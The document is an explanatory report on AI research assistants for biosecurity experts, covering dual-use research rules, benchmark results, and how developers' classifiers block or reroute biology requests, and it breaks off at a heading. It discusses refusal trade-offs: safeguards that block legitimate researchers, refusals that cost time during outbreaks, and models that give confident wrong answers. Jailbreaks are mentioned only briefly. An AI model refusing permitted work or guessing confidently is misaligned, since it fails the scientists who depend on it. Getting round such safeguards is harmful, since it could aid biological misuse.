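# An AI research assistant for biosecurity experts: how to make it helpful and safe, and which tasks are hardest

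## Biosecurity work and the dual-use problem

Biosecurity is the work of preventing the deliberate misuse, theft or release of dangerous pathogens, toxins and related knowledge. Biosecurity experts read papers, analyse genetic data, plan experiments and write risk assessments. AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can now help with all of these tasks. But stopping a pathogen often requires the same knowledge as using it to cause harm. Developers therefore limit which biology questions their assistants will answer, and scientists, developers and governments disagree about how strict those limits should be.

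### Who does the work

The term "biosecurity expert" covers several professions, and few people work in every part of the field. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides it into five parts: prevention, detection, attribution (establishing who was behind an attack), readiness and response, and resilience.

Outbreak surveillance staff mostly work in public health agencies. They review case reports, wastewater samples and the genomes of circulating pathogens, and decide which unusual signals to follow up. Vaccine and drug researchers grow pathogens or parts of them, test candidate products in cells and animals, and spend a lot of time finding out why experiments failed. Synthesis-screening teams work for companies that make DNA and RNA to order. When software flags an order because the sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism, the team works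 out what the match means and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

Biosafety officers keep laboratories from infecting their own staff and neighbours. ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for this work, has members in universities, government laboratories, biotechnology companies, healthcare organisations and public health agencies. The US National Institutes of Health's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy, describes the job fairly well. The officer inspects laboratories and their equipment, checks that researchers follow the conditions of their approval, investigates accidents and advises people planning new work.

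Threat analysts in intelligence services, defence ministries and think tanks estimate which states or groups could build a biological weapon and how the effort could be detected. To do this, they read the open literature for what an attacker could use. Policy advisers turn other biosecurity experts' findings into rules. They spend most of their time on drafts, consultations and briefings for officials who may never have worked in a laboratory.

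### What "dual-use" means

Biosafety means preventing accidents and unintended exposure in biological work, while biosecurity means guarding against people who intend harm or take material they have no right to. The same measure often serves both. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gives the example of tracking dangerous materials and controlling access to them, which makes theft harder and also keeps untrained people away.

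Research, equipment or knowledge is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful purposes. Much of ordinary medicine is dual-use. The measles vaccine contains live, weakened virus, so its manufacturers have to grow the virus it protects against. Captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, came out of research on the venom of a Brazilian pit viper. Flat rules against helping anyone grow a pathogen or explaining how a toxin acts on the body would have stopped the development of both medicines.

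Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or enhanced biological property. The term technically includes engineering bacteria to produce human insulin, which is uncontroversial. The controversy is about a much smaller set of experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. Some scientists defend these experiments as a way to learn which changes to watch for in natural pathogens. Critics answer that the experiments themselves may create a more dangerous pathogen.

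AI developers use the term "refusal" when a model, or a filter attached to it, declines to answer a request. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers for restricted content. If a vaccine researcher asks why a virus culture is failing and the safeguard blocks the question, that is a false positive. If a would-be attacker asks something dangerous and gets an answer, that is a false negative. Tightening a given safeguard generally reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and the two errors are hard to compare. A false positive wastes somebody's afternoon, and that person usually complains. A false negative almost always leads to no harm, but in the worst case it contributes to an epidemic, and the developer may never learn of the error.

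Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the other means available to them. A model that recites a virology textbook gives no uplift to someone who already owns and understands the book. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, add that uplift depends on what the user already knows: a person with some university biology may gain more than a novice, because they can ask better questions and judge the replies.

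### How institutions judged dual-use research before AI

Research institutions had to decide which dangerous-looking work should go ahead long before chatbots existed. The US system grew out of guidelines that NIH introduced nearly 50 years ago on recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources.

Institutional biosafety committees make many of the day-to-day judgements. These local panels must approve covered work before it starts. Under the draft policy that NIH published in August 2026, a committee needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. Members assess the organism, what the researchers plan to do to it, the building, the procedures and the training of the people involved. Approval lasts at most three years, and the committee must review any change that could affect safety before it is made.

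Committees use two scales that outsiders easily confuse. Risk groups, numbered one to four, classify organisms by how severe the illness is, how readily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Biosafety levels, also numbered one to four, classify laboratories by their ventilation, protective equipment and working practices. The risk group is only the starting point for choosing a level, because a weakened strain may need less containment than its parent, and a procedure that throws droplets into the air may need more.

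To address misuse, funders defined categories of research of concern. A 2012 federal policy directed agencies to look for particular kinds of experiments on a short list of agents and toxins, and a 2014 policy gave institutions a role in the search. Guidance on pathogens that could cause a pandemic followed in 2017, and a 2024 policy combined the earlier policies and guidance. Separately, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer the most dangerous agents, and its rules are legally binding regardless of who funds the research.

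### The US rules in December 2026

Two documents from the summer of 2026 are changing this system. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and bars federal money for what it terms dangerous gain-of-function research. Research falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

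- making a biological agent more harmful
- undermining immunity to it, or a vaccine against it
- making it resist treatment or prevention, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals.

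*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) points out that the older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy judges research by its possible consequences. A list is easy to apply, but it will not include newly discovered or newly designed organisms. Judging by consequences can cover them, but it makes the rules less certain. Research that could "potentially" produce one of the outcomes may still be funded after review, and the test of potential is whether experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". Two competent virologists could easily disagree about that. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion. The infectious disease experts in Infection Control Today's *Experts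 Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry instead that limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less ready for the next outbreak. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, but leaves reviewers to weigh that benefit against the danger case by case.

Under the new policy, the lead scientist first states in writing whether the proposal meets either definition. If it might, the scientist and a review panel at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and panel then prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, which go to a single independent body serving the whole government. That body has 90 days, where practicable, to make its recommendation, or 30 in emergencies and urgent national security cases. If funded work becomes research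 that the policy bans, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy has two large gaps, both of which the U.S. government acknowledges. It works through funding, so a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and a complete ban would need new legislation. It also does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory, so they almost never cover a conversation with an AI assistant.

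Much of this has yet to be put into practice. An executive order of May 2025 had already suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told scientists how the agency would carry out the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The deadline for those requirements is unclear because one passage of the July policy gives agencies 120 days, which ran out on 17 November, and another gives them 180, which runs to mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the projects as paused and the guidance as pending in November 2026.

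The other document is the draft NIH biosafety policy of 19 August. The existing guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, so work with an unmodified dangerous virus can fall outside them. The draft would extend oversight to biohazards generally, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that spread disease). It would apply to all such research at any institution that takes NIH money, whoever funds the project. In exchange, it would simplify review of low-risk work. An individual or a small subgroup of the institution's committee could approve routine studies, while the full committee would review the more dangerous organisms and most genetic modification. NIH would have to approve work on any agent too new to have a recommended containment level before that work began. Institutions would post their committee minutes and incident reports online.

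The NIH draft also takes AI into account, as its definition of a novel organism mentions those made using synthetic biology together with artificial intelligence. For constructs that combine sequences from several sources, reviewers would start by assuming that each sequence functions as it did in its original host. The comment period closed on 19 October. As of November 2026, the draft was still under consideration, so the old guidelines still applied.

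### What an AI assistant changes

An assistant replies in seconds, and nobody can take the reply back. A review committee has time to ask for more documents, send the biosafety officer to look at a room, or approve the project on condition that the researchers drop one experiment. It can also halt the work later if something goes wrong.

The committee also knows far more than the assistant. Chan and colleagues argue that the danger of biological AI depends on the user's expertise and intent, the laboratory tools and materials they can reach, and the safeguards around them, as well as on what the system can do. A typed question contains little of this information. The assistant has only the conversation and perhaps some account details, and it usually receives one piece of a project, while a committee would have the whole protocol.

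The risk also depends on who is asking. Everyone who comes before a biosafety committee has an employer, a laboratory and a reputation to lose, but a public assistant serves vaccine researchers, curious students and occasionally people with bad intentions through the same interface. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disrupted five potential cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic found intent difficult to determine, especially when sophisticated users hid their motives, and concluded that it would need evidence about accounts and institutions to tell which users were legitimate.

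Users with good intentions can still cause accidents. GovAI expects AI to draw in more "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who mean no harm but handle dangerous materials at the margins of normal oversight. Even if an assistant judged their motives perfectly, it could not tell whether they had a working safety cabinet.

A surveillance analyst who finds an unfamiliar mutation in a circulating virus might ask the assistant whether it would weaken the current vaccine. Health officials need to know quickly, but the answer would also interest anyone hoping to make a virus that the vaccine does not stop. Making such a virus is one of the seven outcomes in the July policy. A scientist who wanted federal money to test the idea in a laboratory might wait three months for a recommendation, while the analyst, or someone posing as one, expects a reply within minutes.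 The assistant has to decide what to do when an answer is both useful and dangerous.

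## What experts need from an assistant and how well current models provide it

A surveillance analyst with an unfamiliar mutation needs a correct answer, whatever the developer decides about safety. Experts want an assistant to act roughly like a good colleague: it should say plainly when a study is weak, admit when it is unsure, give sources they can open, and tell them when they are wrong. *The Claude Science product guide*, from Anthropic, reports that 91% of the scientists the company interviewed wanted more AI in their research, while 79% named trust and reliability as the main barrier to adopting it.

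Developers and outside researchers published many tests of AI models' biological ability in 2026. Most of these tests grade only the final answer, so they measure a model's accuracy better than its honesty when it might be wrong.

### Reading and weighing the literature

Experts need an assistant that can find the important papers in the literature, report their findings and identify the weak ones. Current assistants are much better at finding and summarizing papers than at judging their quality. Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Anthropic's research application, Claude Science, to build a team of agents (AI models that carry out multi-step work with software tools). The agents read thousands of papers and stored each one's central claim and main numerical result before drafting a review. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is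 now available* (2026), such a review could once take Lecoq's team two years. Lecoq now has about ten, many over 100 pages long.

The reviews still need careful human checking. Mackenzie's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* reports that they contained occasional mistakes and that the software could not open papers behind paywalls. Lecoq also found that it could only partly judge a paper's quality, as opposed to counting how many papers support an idea. The last two limitations matter in biosecurity because the literature on a rare pathogen may consist of a few small studies. Counting them is then nearly worthless, and the one paper behind a paywall may contradict the rest. An assistant should at least list any papers it could not read.

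### Analysing sequence and outbreak data

Some of the most impressive scores come from bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a test of 99 questions that specialists wrote around real, messy datasets. In one question, Claude receives genetic data from a patient and has to identify the patient's virus, which a separate laboratory test has already established. Because the answers are facts about the samples rather than a scientist's conclusions, the test can include questions that no person has managed to solve. Claude could install software, consult public databases and use any method.

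Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions, and 76 were solved by at least one expert. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on those 76 and 23.5% on the 23 that no expert solved, where the strongest model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 30%. Genentech and Roche built a similar test of 100 tasks, CompBioBench, on which Opus 4.6 scored 81%.

The 30% is a real achievement, but it does not mean that Claude is better than the experts overall. Questions entered the second group because people had failed them, so any correct answer puts Claude ahead. There is no matching group of questions that Claude failed and experts solved. The first group overstates how well the experts did, because a question entered it if at least one of five people solved it. A typical expert working alone would have scored below 100%. Some of the 23 questions in the second group may also be impossible. The question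 writers had to show that the signal was in the data, which is easier than showing that anyone could find it from scratch.

Scores are lower on outbreak work. *BioSecBench-Surveillance*, by Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, tests agents on 100 tasks from the genomic surveillance of pathogens. In each task, the agent must make a decision partway through a workflow, using only the data and context that a human analyst would have at that point. The researchers tested sixteen pairings of a model with software that gives it tools. The best two, built on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, got 50.2% of their gradable attempts right, and the average was 41%. Opus 4.8 scored 39% when paired with different software.

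The agents nearly always chose the right programs. Their mistakes came from related choices, such as which reference genome to compare against or where to set a cutoff. They scored lowest, at 20%, on anomaly detection, which means noticing something out of place in a sample without knowing in advance what to look for. When a sample contained a small amount of a dangerous organism, they often dismissed it as background, although early warning depends on catching such small amounts.

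Bhasin and colleagues left out tasks without a single agreed answer, although such tasks make up much of real surveillance. They also excluded refusals from the scores. Some models refused nearly a third of the tasks, so the percentages for different models are based on slightly different sets of tasks.

LatchBio, the company that ran the surveillance benchmark, found a similar limit on performance in a second benchmark, whose 111 tasks require agents to work out the properties of viruses, bacteria and toxins from data. The best configuration, which used Claude Opus 5, scored 50.3%. In one task, two kinds of measurement disagreed and the correct response was to wait for a confirming experiment, but almost no agent did. Good analysts say "we can't tell yet" fairly often, and these agents seem to have difficulty doing so.

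### Planning and critiquing studies

An expert planning a study needs someone to find the flaws before a reviewer or regulator does. OpenAI built its GPT-Rosalind model for life-science research and offers it only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* includes an example of a frank critique. The user asks whether results from a 12-patient trial of a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, would support accelerated approval in the United States.

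The answer first says that the evidence is not strong enough, then explains each flaw. One of the tests cannot distinguish the protein made by the therapy from the patient's own. The comparison group comes from a published registry, not the trial. Boys of this age may also gain movement skills for a while without treatment. This bluntness is useful because the answer also lists the data or design change that would fix each flaw.

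The example is still easier than real consulting because the user asked for a "hard-nosed critique". An expert who is sure of a flawed plan usually asks only for help carrying it out, so the assistant has to raise the problem without being asked. The scoring guide also gives points for each real flaw and lists no deductions for imaginary ones. A model could therefore score well by objecting to everything, which would quickly exhaust a working scientist.

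The example comes from LifeSciBench, a set of 750 tasks that, as LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* explains, experts both wrote and reviewed. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares the June version of the model with GPT-5.5, the general model it grew out of, on this and three other tests:

| Test | Work covered | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Research tasks from practising scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% |
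| LabWorkBench | How changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| MedChemBench | Drug chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genomic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |

Specialised training raised GPT-Rosalind's scores by one to seven percentage points, but the model still failed more than 70% of the time on the two hardest tests. OpenAI designed all four tests itself. It used private data for LabWorkBench, so models could not have memorised the answers, but outsiders also cannot check them. OpenAI did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind on virology, so these scores are weak evidence of its value to researchers who work on dangerous viruses.

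OpenAI's earlier results show a similar pattern. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the first version of the model beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public test of research skills. On BixBench, a public test of biological data analysis, GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, according to The Decoder.

A third test used unpublished RNA sequences from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The best of GPT-Rosalind's ten submissions predicting what the sequences do ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 past scores by human experts. But a scientist with ten predictions and no answer key would not know which one to trust.

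Working scientists describe more ordinary benefits. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, told Mackenzie that Claude Science very often suggests the three next steps he already had in mind, plus a couple of new ones. Some of the ideas lead nowhere, but his team finds that out faster.

### Designing countermeasures

Many drugs work by attaching to a target, such as a protein on the surface of a virus. A binder is a small protein that does this, and designing one from scratch has historically taken a specialist weeks or months. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Two outside laboratories made and tested the binders.

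When each model worked on all its targets at once for 48 hours, Opus 4.8 had a hit rate (the share of designs that bind) of 22.6%, and Mythos Preview had 26.7%. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%. It later reported nearly 50% across 12 targets for Claude Mythos 5.1, a newer model for vetted users.

The technical report *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes campaigns in which Claude made every design decision but relied on human knowledge supplied at the start, in a prompt of about 16,000 words that set out how an expert runs such a project. Nobody gave human designers the same targets, tools and budget, so the experiment cannot show that Claude is better than they are. Each campaign ran only once, and most of the targets were already well studied.

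More importantly for medicine, the laboratories measured only whether the proteins attached to their targets, and a protein may attach firmly to a viral protein without stopping the virus. One target was a surface protein of Nipah virus. Claude's designs bound it less tightly than the best entries in an open competition, although those entries attached to a different part of the protein.

The software scores that Claude used to rank its designs were also poor predictors of failure. None of its 90 designs for one bacterial protein worked, yet they had scored nearly as well as designs for much easier targets. Only laboratory tests, which take weeks, could distinguish the two groups. In an outbreak, Claude could therefore speed up the design of a treatment, but testing and manufacturing would take about as long as before. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot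 Do in Biosecurity* (2026), likewise expects that AI will speed up vaccine development but that laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

### Writing up and advising on policy

A written risk assessment should make clear how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion. In a chemistry example from Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 analysed a contract laboratory's raw data on one compound. Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared after a follow-up test, then checked its work, found that only two had, and corrected the report. It also listed caveats, including that the instrument measures mass only to the nearest whole unit. Its purity figure was 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This was a single routine sample, but an expert would hope to see corrections and caveats like these.

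Policy advisers depend on such caveats even more, because many cannot spot technical errors themselves. An assistant should distinguish the text of a rule from people's interpretations of it, and the scientific evidence from the choice of how much risk to accept. It should also point out when a document contradicts itself. The US policy of July 2026, for example, gives two different dates for the agencies' deadline, and an assistant that confidently reported only one would mislead an adviser who had not read the whole policy.

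Developers have published little that measures this kind of help. LifeSciBench comes closest, with tasks on communicating findings and preparing for regulators, but advising a drug company is quite different from advising a health minister.

### Guesses and answers that change

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates a model's hallucination rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly. A model can therefore lower its rate by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%.

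Other leading models guess far more often. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. The October article also reports 11% for Carbon at high effort. The 4% is for medium effort, so a user's settings can matter too.

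A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is very small, comes third with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have got about 12% of all the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it did not get right. Carbon at medium effort cannot have got more than 4% wrong. Someone who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable 5.2, but Carbon would be safer for anyone who has to act without checking. The questions cover business, law, health, software and other fields, so the rates for virology alone could be quite different.

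Claude Opus 4.6 was also less consistent on the BioMysteryBench questions that experts couldn't solve. It attempted every question five times. Of the expert-solvable questions it got right at least once, it got 86% right four or five times. Of the questions experts couldn't solve but it got right at least once, it got 44% right four or five times and another 44% only once or twice. An expert who asks such a question once can't tell whether the answer came from a dependable method or luck.

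Errors in retrieving data can have a large effect on outbreak work. Luebbert, writing on Anthropic's website in June 2026, describes VirBench, a set of 120 requests for viral sequences from a public database that virologists use every day. The systems tested had average accuracies from 16.9% to 91.3%. One request, for Ebola sequences from the 2014 West African epidemic, should have returned 266 records. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 on its first attempt, 15 on the second and 5 on the third.

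Luebbert's team then used each set to estimate when the outbreak began. The complete data gave January 2014. One of the faulty sets gave 1922, which any epidemiologist would reject. The set of 106, which contained no sequences from Guinea, gave April 2014, which looks believable but is three months late.

This is why a confident error usually does more harm than a refusal. When an assistant refuses or says it does not know, the analyst loses time but knows to look elsewhere. A plausible wrong answer gives the analyst no reason to do so, and because retrieving sequences is normally the first step, the mistake carries into every later step. For instance, if records are missing, a diagnostic test could appear to detect every circulating strain when it does not, and clinics might then send infected people home.

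Refusals also do harm, and they do more during an emergency. Two weeks after the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2026, the World Health Organization had reported more than 1,000 confirmed and suspected cases. A quick partial answer that states what is missing would help responders more than a guess or a refusal.

Ordinary software can easily remove some of this unreliability. Luebbert's team wrote a program, gget virus, that turns a given request into the same correct database searches every time. With it, every system scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. Such software can make retrieval dependable even with a cheaper model, but it can't determine whether a faint signal in wastewater deserves attention.

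### Records that an expert can check

An auditable record lets someone else see how an assistant reached a result. Claude Science attaches one to everything it produces. For a figure, the record contains the code that drew it, the software environment the code ran in, a plain-language description and the full conversation. A surveillance analyst could open the record, see which reference genome Claude used, substitute another and rerun the analysis. OpenAI's sequencing plugin keeps a comparable history.

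Claude Science also has a reviewer, a separate agent that checks for incorrect citations, numbers with no traceable origin and figures that do not match their code. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Claude Science*, the reviewer reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and it compares claims with the record without repeating the analysis. It should therefore catch an invented number more readily than a poor choice of method. If Claude picks an unsuitable cutoff and reports it accurately, the claim matches the record, so the reviewer may miss the mistake. Bhasin and colleagues saw this kind of mistake most often.

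Someone who knows the field can find such mistakes in the record if they have time. Reading the code behind one figure may take a few minutes, but checking every source in a 100-page review could take weeks. Francis's group went further and independently validated its brain tumour results. During an outbreak, there may be time to validate only the few results on which a decision depends.

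## The case for blocking dual-use biology by default

Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it offers to the general public, to pass much of a virologist's work to a weaker model. The company's approach is to block dual-use biology for everyone at first, then relax the block as its safeguards improve and it finds ways to vet users. Supporters of this approach know that it frustrates honest scientists, but they think allowing such work by default would be worse.

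### One catastrophe against many lost hours

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but potentially very severe. Unlike most other weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first victims. Anthropic also argues that some practical obstacles have shrunk, because DNA synthesis has become cheaper and standard laboratory kits are easy to get. If a lack of materials stops fewer people, preventing attacks depends more on a lack of know-how, which an assistant can supply. The internet supplies it too, but mixed with errors, and a web page cannot answer a follow-up question when an experiment goes wrong.

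A rough calculation shows why supporters accept so many blocked requests. Suppose a million scientists each lose ten hours to a block, or ten million hours in total. An epidemic that killed a million people, each with 40 years left to live, would destroy about 350 billion hours of life. With these invented figures, the block is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an epidemic by more than about one in 35,000.

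Nobody knows whether a block lowers the chance by one in 35,000 or one in 35 million. Anthropic acknowledges that its staff debate how large the risk is and whether they can meaningfully estimate it. The harm done by the block is also uncertain, because lost hours matter far more during an outbreak.

### Attackers who look like scientists

Sophisticated dangerous users hide their motives, so developers have to block much more than they would if these users were easy to identify. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment, which concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of those programmes would write like any other scientist, so a filter that looked for malicious wording would catch careless people but miss that scientist. A developer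 worried about such users therefore has to judge requests mainly by their subject and technical detail.

The same example also shows a limit of blocking. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of using the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model. It does not believe such states are prioritizing this. The block probably matters most against groups that have some scientific training but could not break into an AI company.

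### Why Anthropic widened the block

Anthropic used to block much less. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its classifiers covered a narrow set of weapons-related requests. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

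Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 defines the two thresholds the company uses to judge this danger. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

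Anthropic treats the model behind Fable 5 as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The model was weak at coming up with open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors, but it could probably speed up an expert team and raise its chances of success. Anthropic added the broad biology block in response. Early research towards a new weapon can look like ordinary advanced biology, so a filter meant to stop it will inevitably block a lot of ordinary research too.

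In one of Anthropic's tests, its models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a small virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished variants of the virus for the test. The strongest models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them specifically for this task. The skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but Anthropic warned that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, however, so the result is still a long way from designing a pathogen.

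### How the block works

The block begins with a written set of rules, which Anthropic calls the classifier's constitution, describing which biology content the classifier should restrict and which it should allow. Anthropic's staff use the rules to develop examples for training the classifier, which then checks conversations with Fable. To change what the classifier blocks, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and retrain the classifier without retraining Fable.

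Anthropic illustrates the result with a diagram that runs from clearly harmless requests, through dual-use ones, to clearly harmful ones. The classifier blocks everything past a boundary that Anthropic deliberately places slightly inside the harmless part. It therefore also blocks some requests that are very probably fine, and these form the safety margin.

The margin is there because classifiers make mistakes, especially on borderline requests. If the boundary lay exactly where dual-use content begins, a small error could let a dangerous request through. With a margin, most small errors affect harmless requests instead. The margin should also help against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model or its safeguards into allowing restricted content. A disguised request may still look suspicious enough to be blocked.

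A blocked biology request usually goes to a less capable model, a step Anthropic calls a fallback. In the Claude apps, the user sees a notice and the name of the model that wrote the reply. Anthropic considers a fallback much better for the user than an outright refusal. But the weaker model has its own safeguards, so it may block the request too.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page, describes several details that matter to working scientists:

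- The classifier checks everything that Fable reads, including files and search results. An analyst could ask for help formatting a table and lose access to Fable because an attached paper discusses a virus.
- After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. The original request is still in the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again.
- Developers who connect their own software to Claude have to set up fallbacks themselves. Without them, a blocked request returns no answer, which could stop an automated analysis halfway through.
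- Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before Fable has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It charges separately for the weaker model's answer, though it gives a credit for part of the extra processing.

### From the June launch to Fable 5.2

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic later suspended access to Fable 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, in over 99% of cases, blocked the jailbreak that had led to US export controls.

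Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for the biology classifier. It described harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. It announced the new version on 7 August. In its tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school or university biology, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and requests in those areas now went to the newer Opus 5.

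An 85% reduction is large, but Anthropic did not say how many more dangerous requests the new classifier might let through. It said only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic attributed the improvement to both a better classifier and a boundary that now allows more requests. A better classifier can reduce false positives without letting more dangerous requests through, but moving the boundary usually adds some risk.

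Later versions kept the restrictions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic again judged that the underlying model fell short of CB-2, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Fable 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but asked what test result would have changed the company's mind.

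In December 2026, Fable 5.2 still passes a large fraction of dual-use biology requests to Opus 5. Anthropic gives virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design as examples, and does not recommend any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. The latest biology classifier update Anthropic lists is from 6 August. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

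The safeguards make little difference to some other scientific work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents. This supports the claim that blocking one subject leaves users in other fields with nearly the full model. It does not help virologists, whose work may fall entirely within the blocked subject.

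### What other developers restrict

Anthropic reviewed the safety frameworks that leading AI developers had published by July 2025 and found that every one mentioned biological risk. But the developers chose different ways to deal with it.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent, published in July 2025, describes a two-stage check. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model then reasons about whether the content belongs to a restricted category. The second model reviews a question about viruses before it can be blocked, whereas Fable's classifier is more likely to send it straight to a weaker model.

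Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines a capability level at which a model could seriously help people seeking biological and other weapons of mass destruction, and calls for stronger protections at that level. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework describes filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, a much smaller area than virology. These documents predate all three companies' current models, so they are better evidence of the companies' general approaches than of today's exact limits.

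OpenAI also limits who can use some of its models, such as GPT-Rosalind. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes a similar arrangement for OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity models.

### The complaint about basic questions

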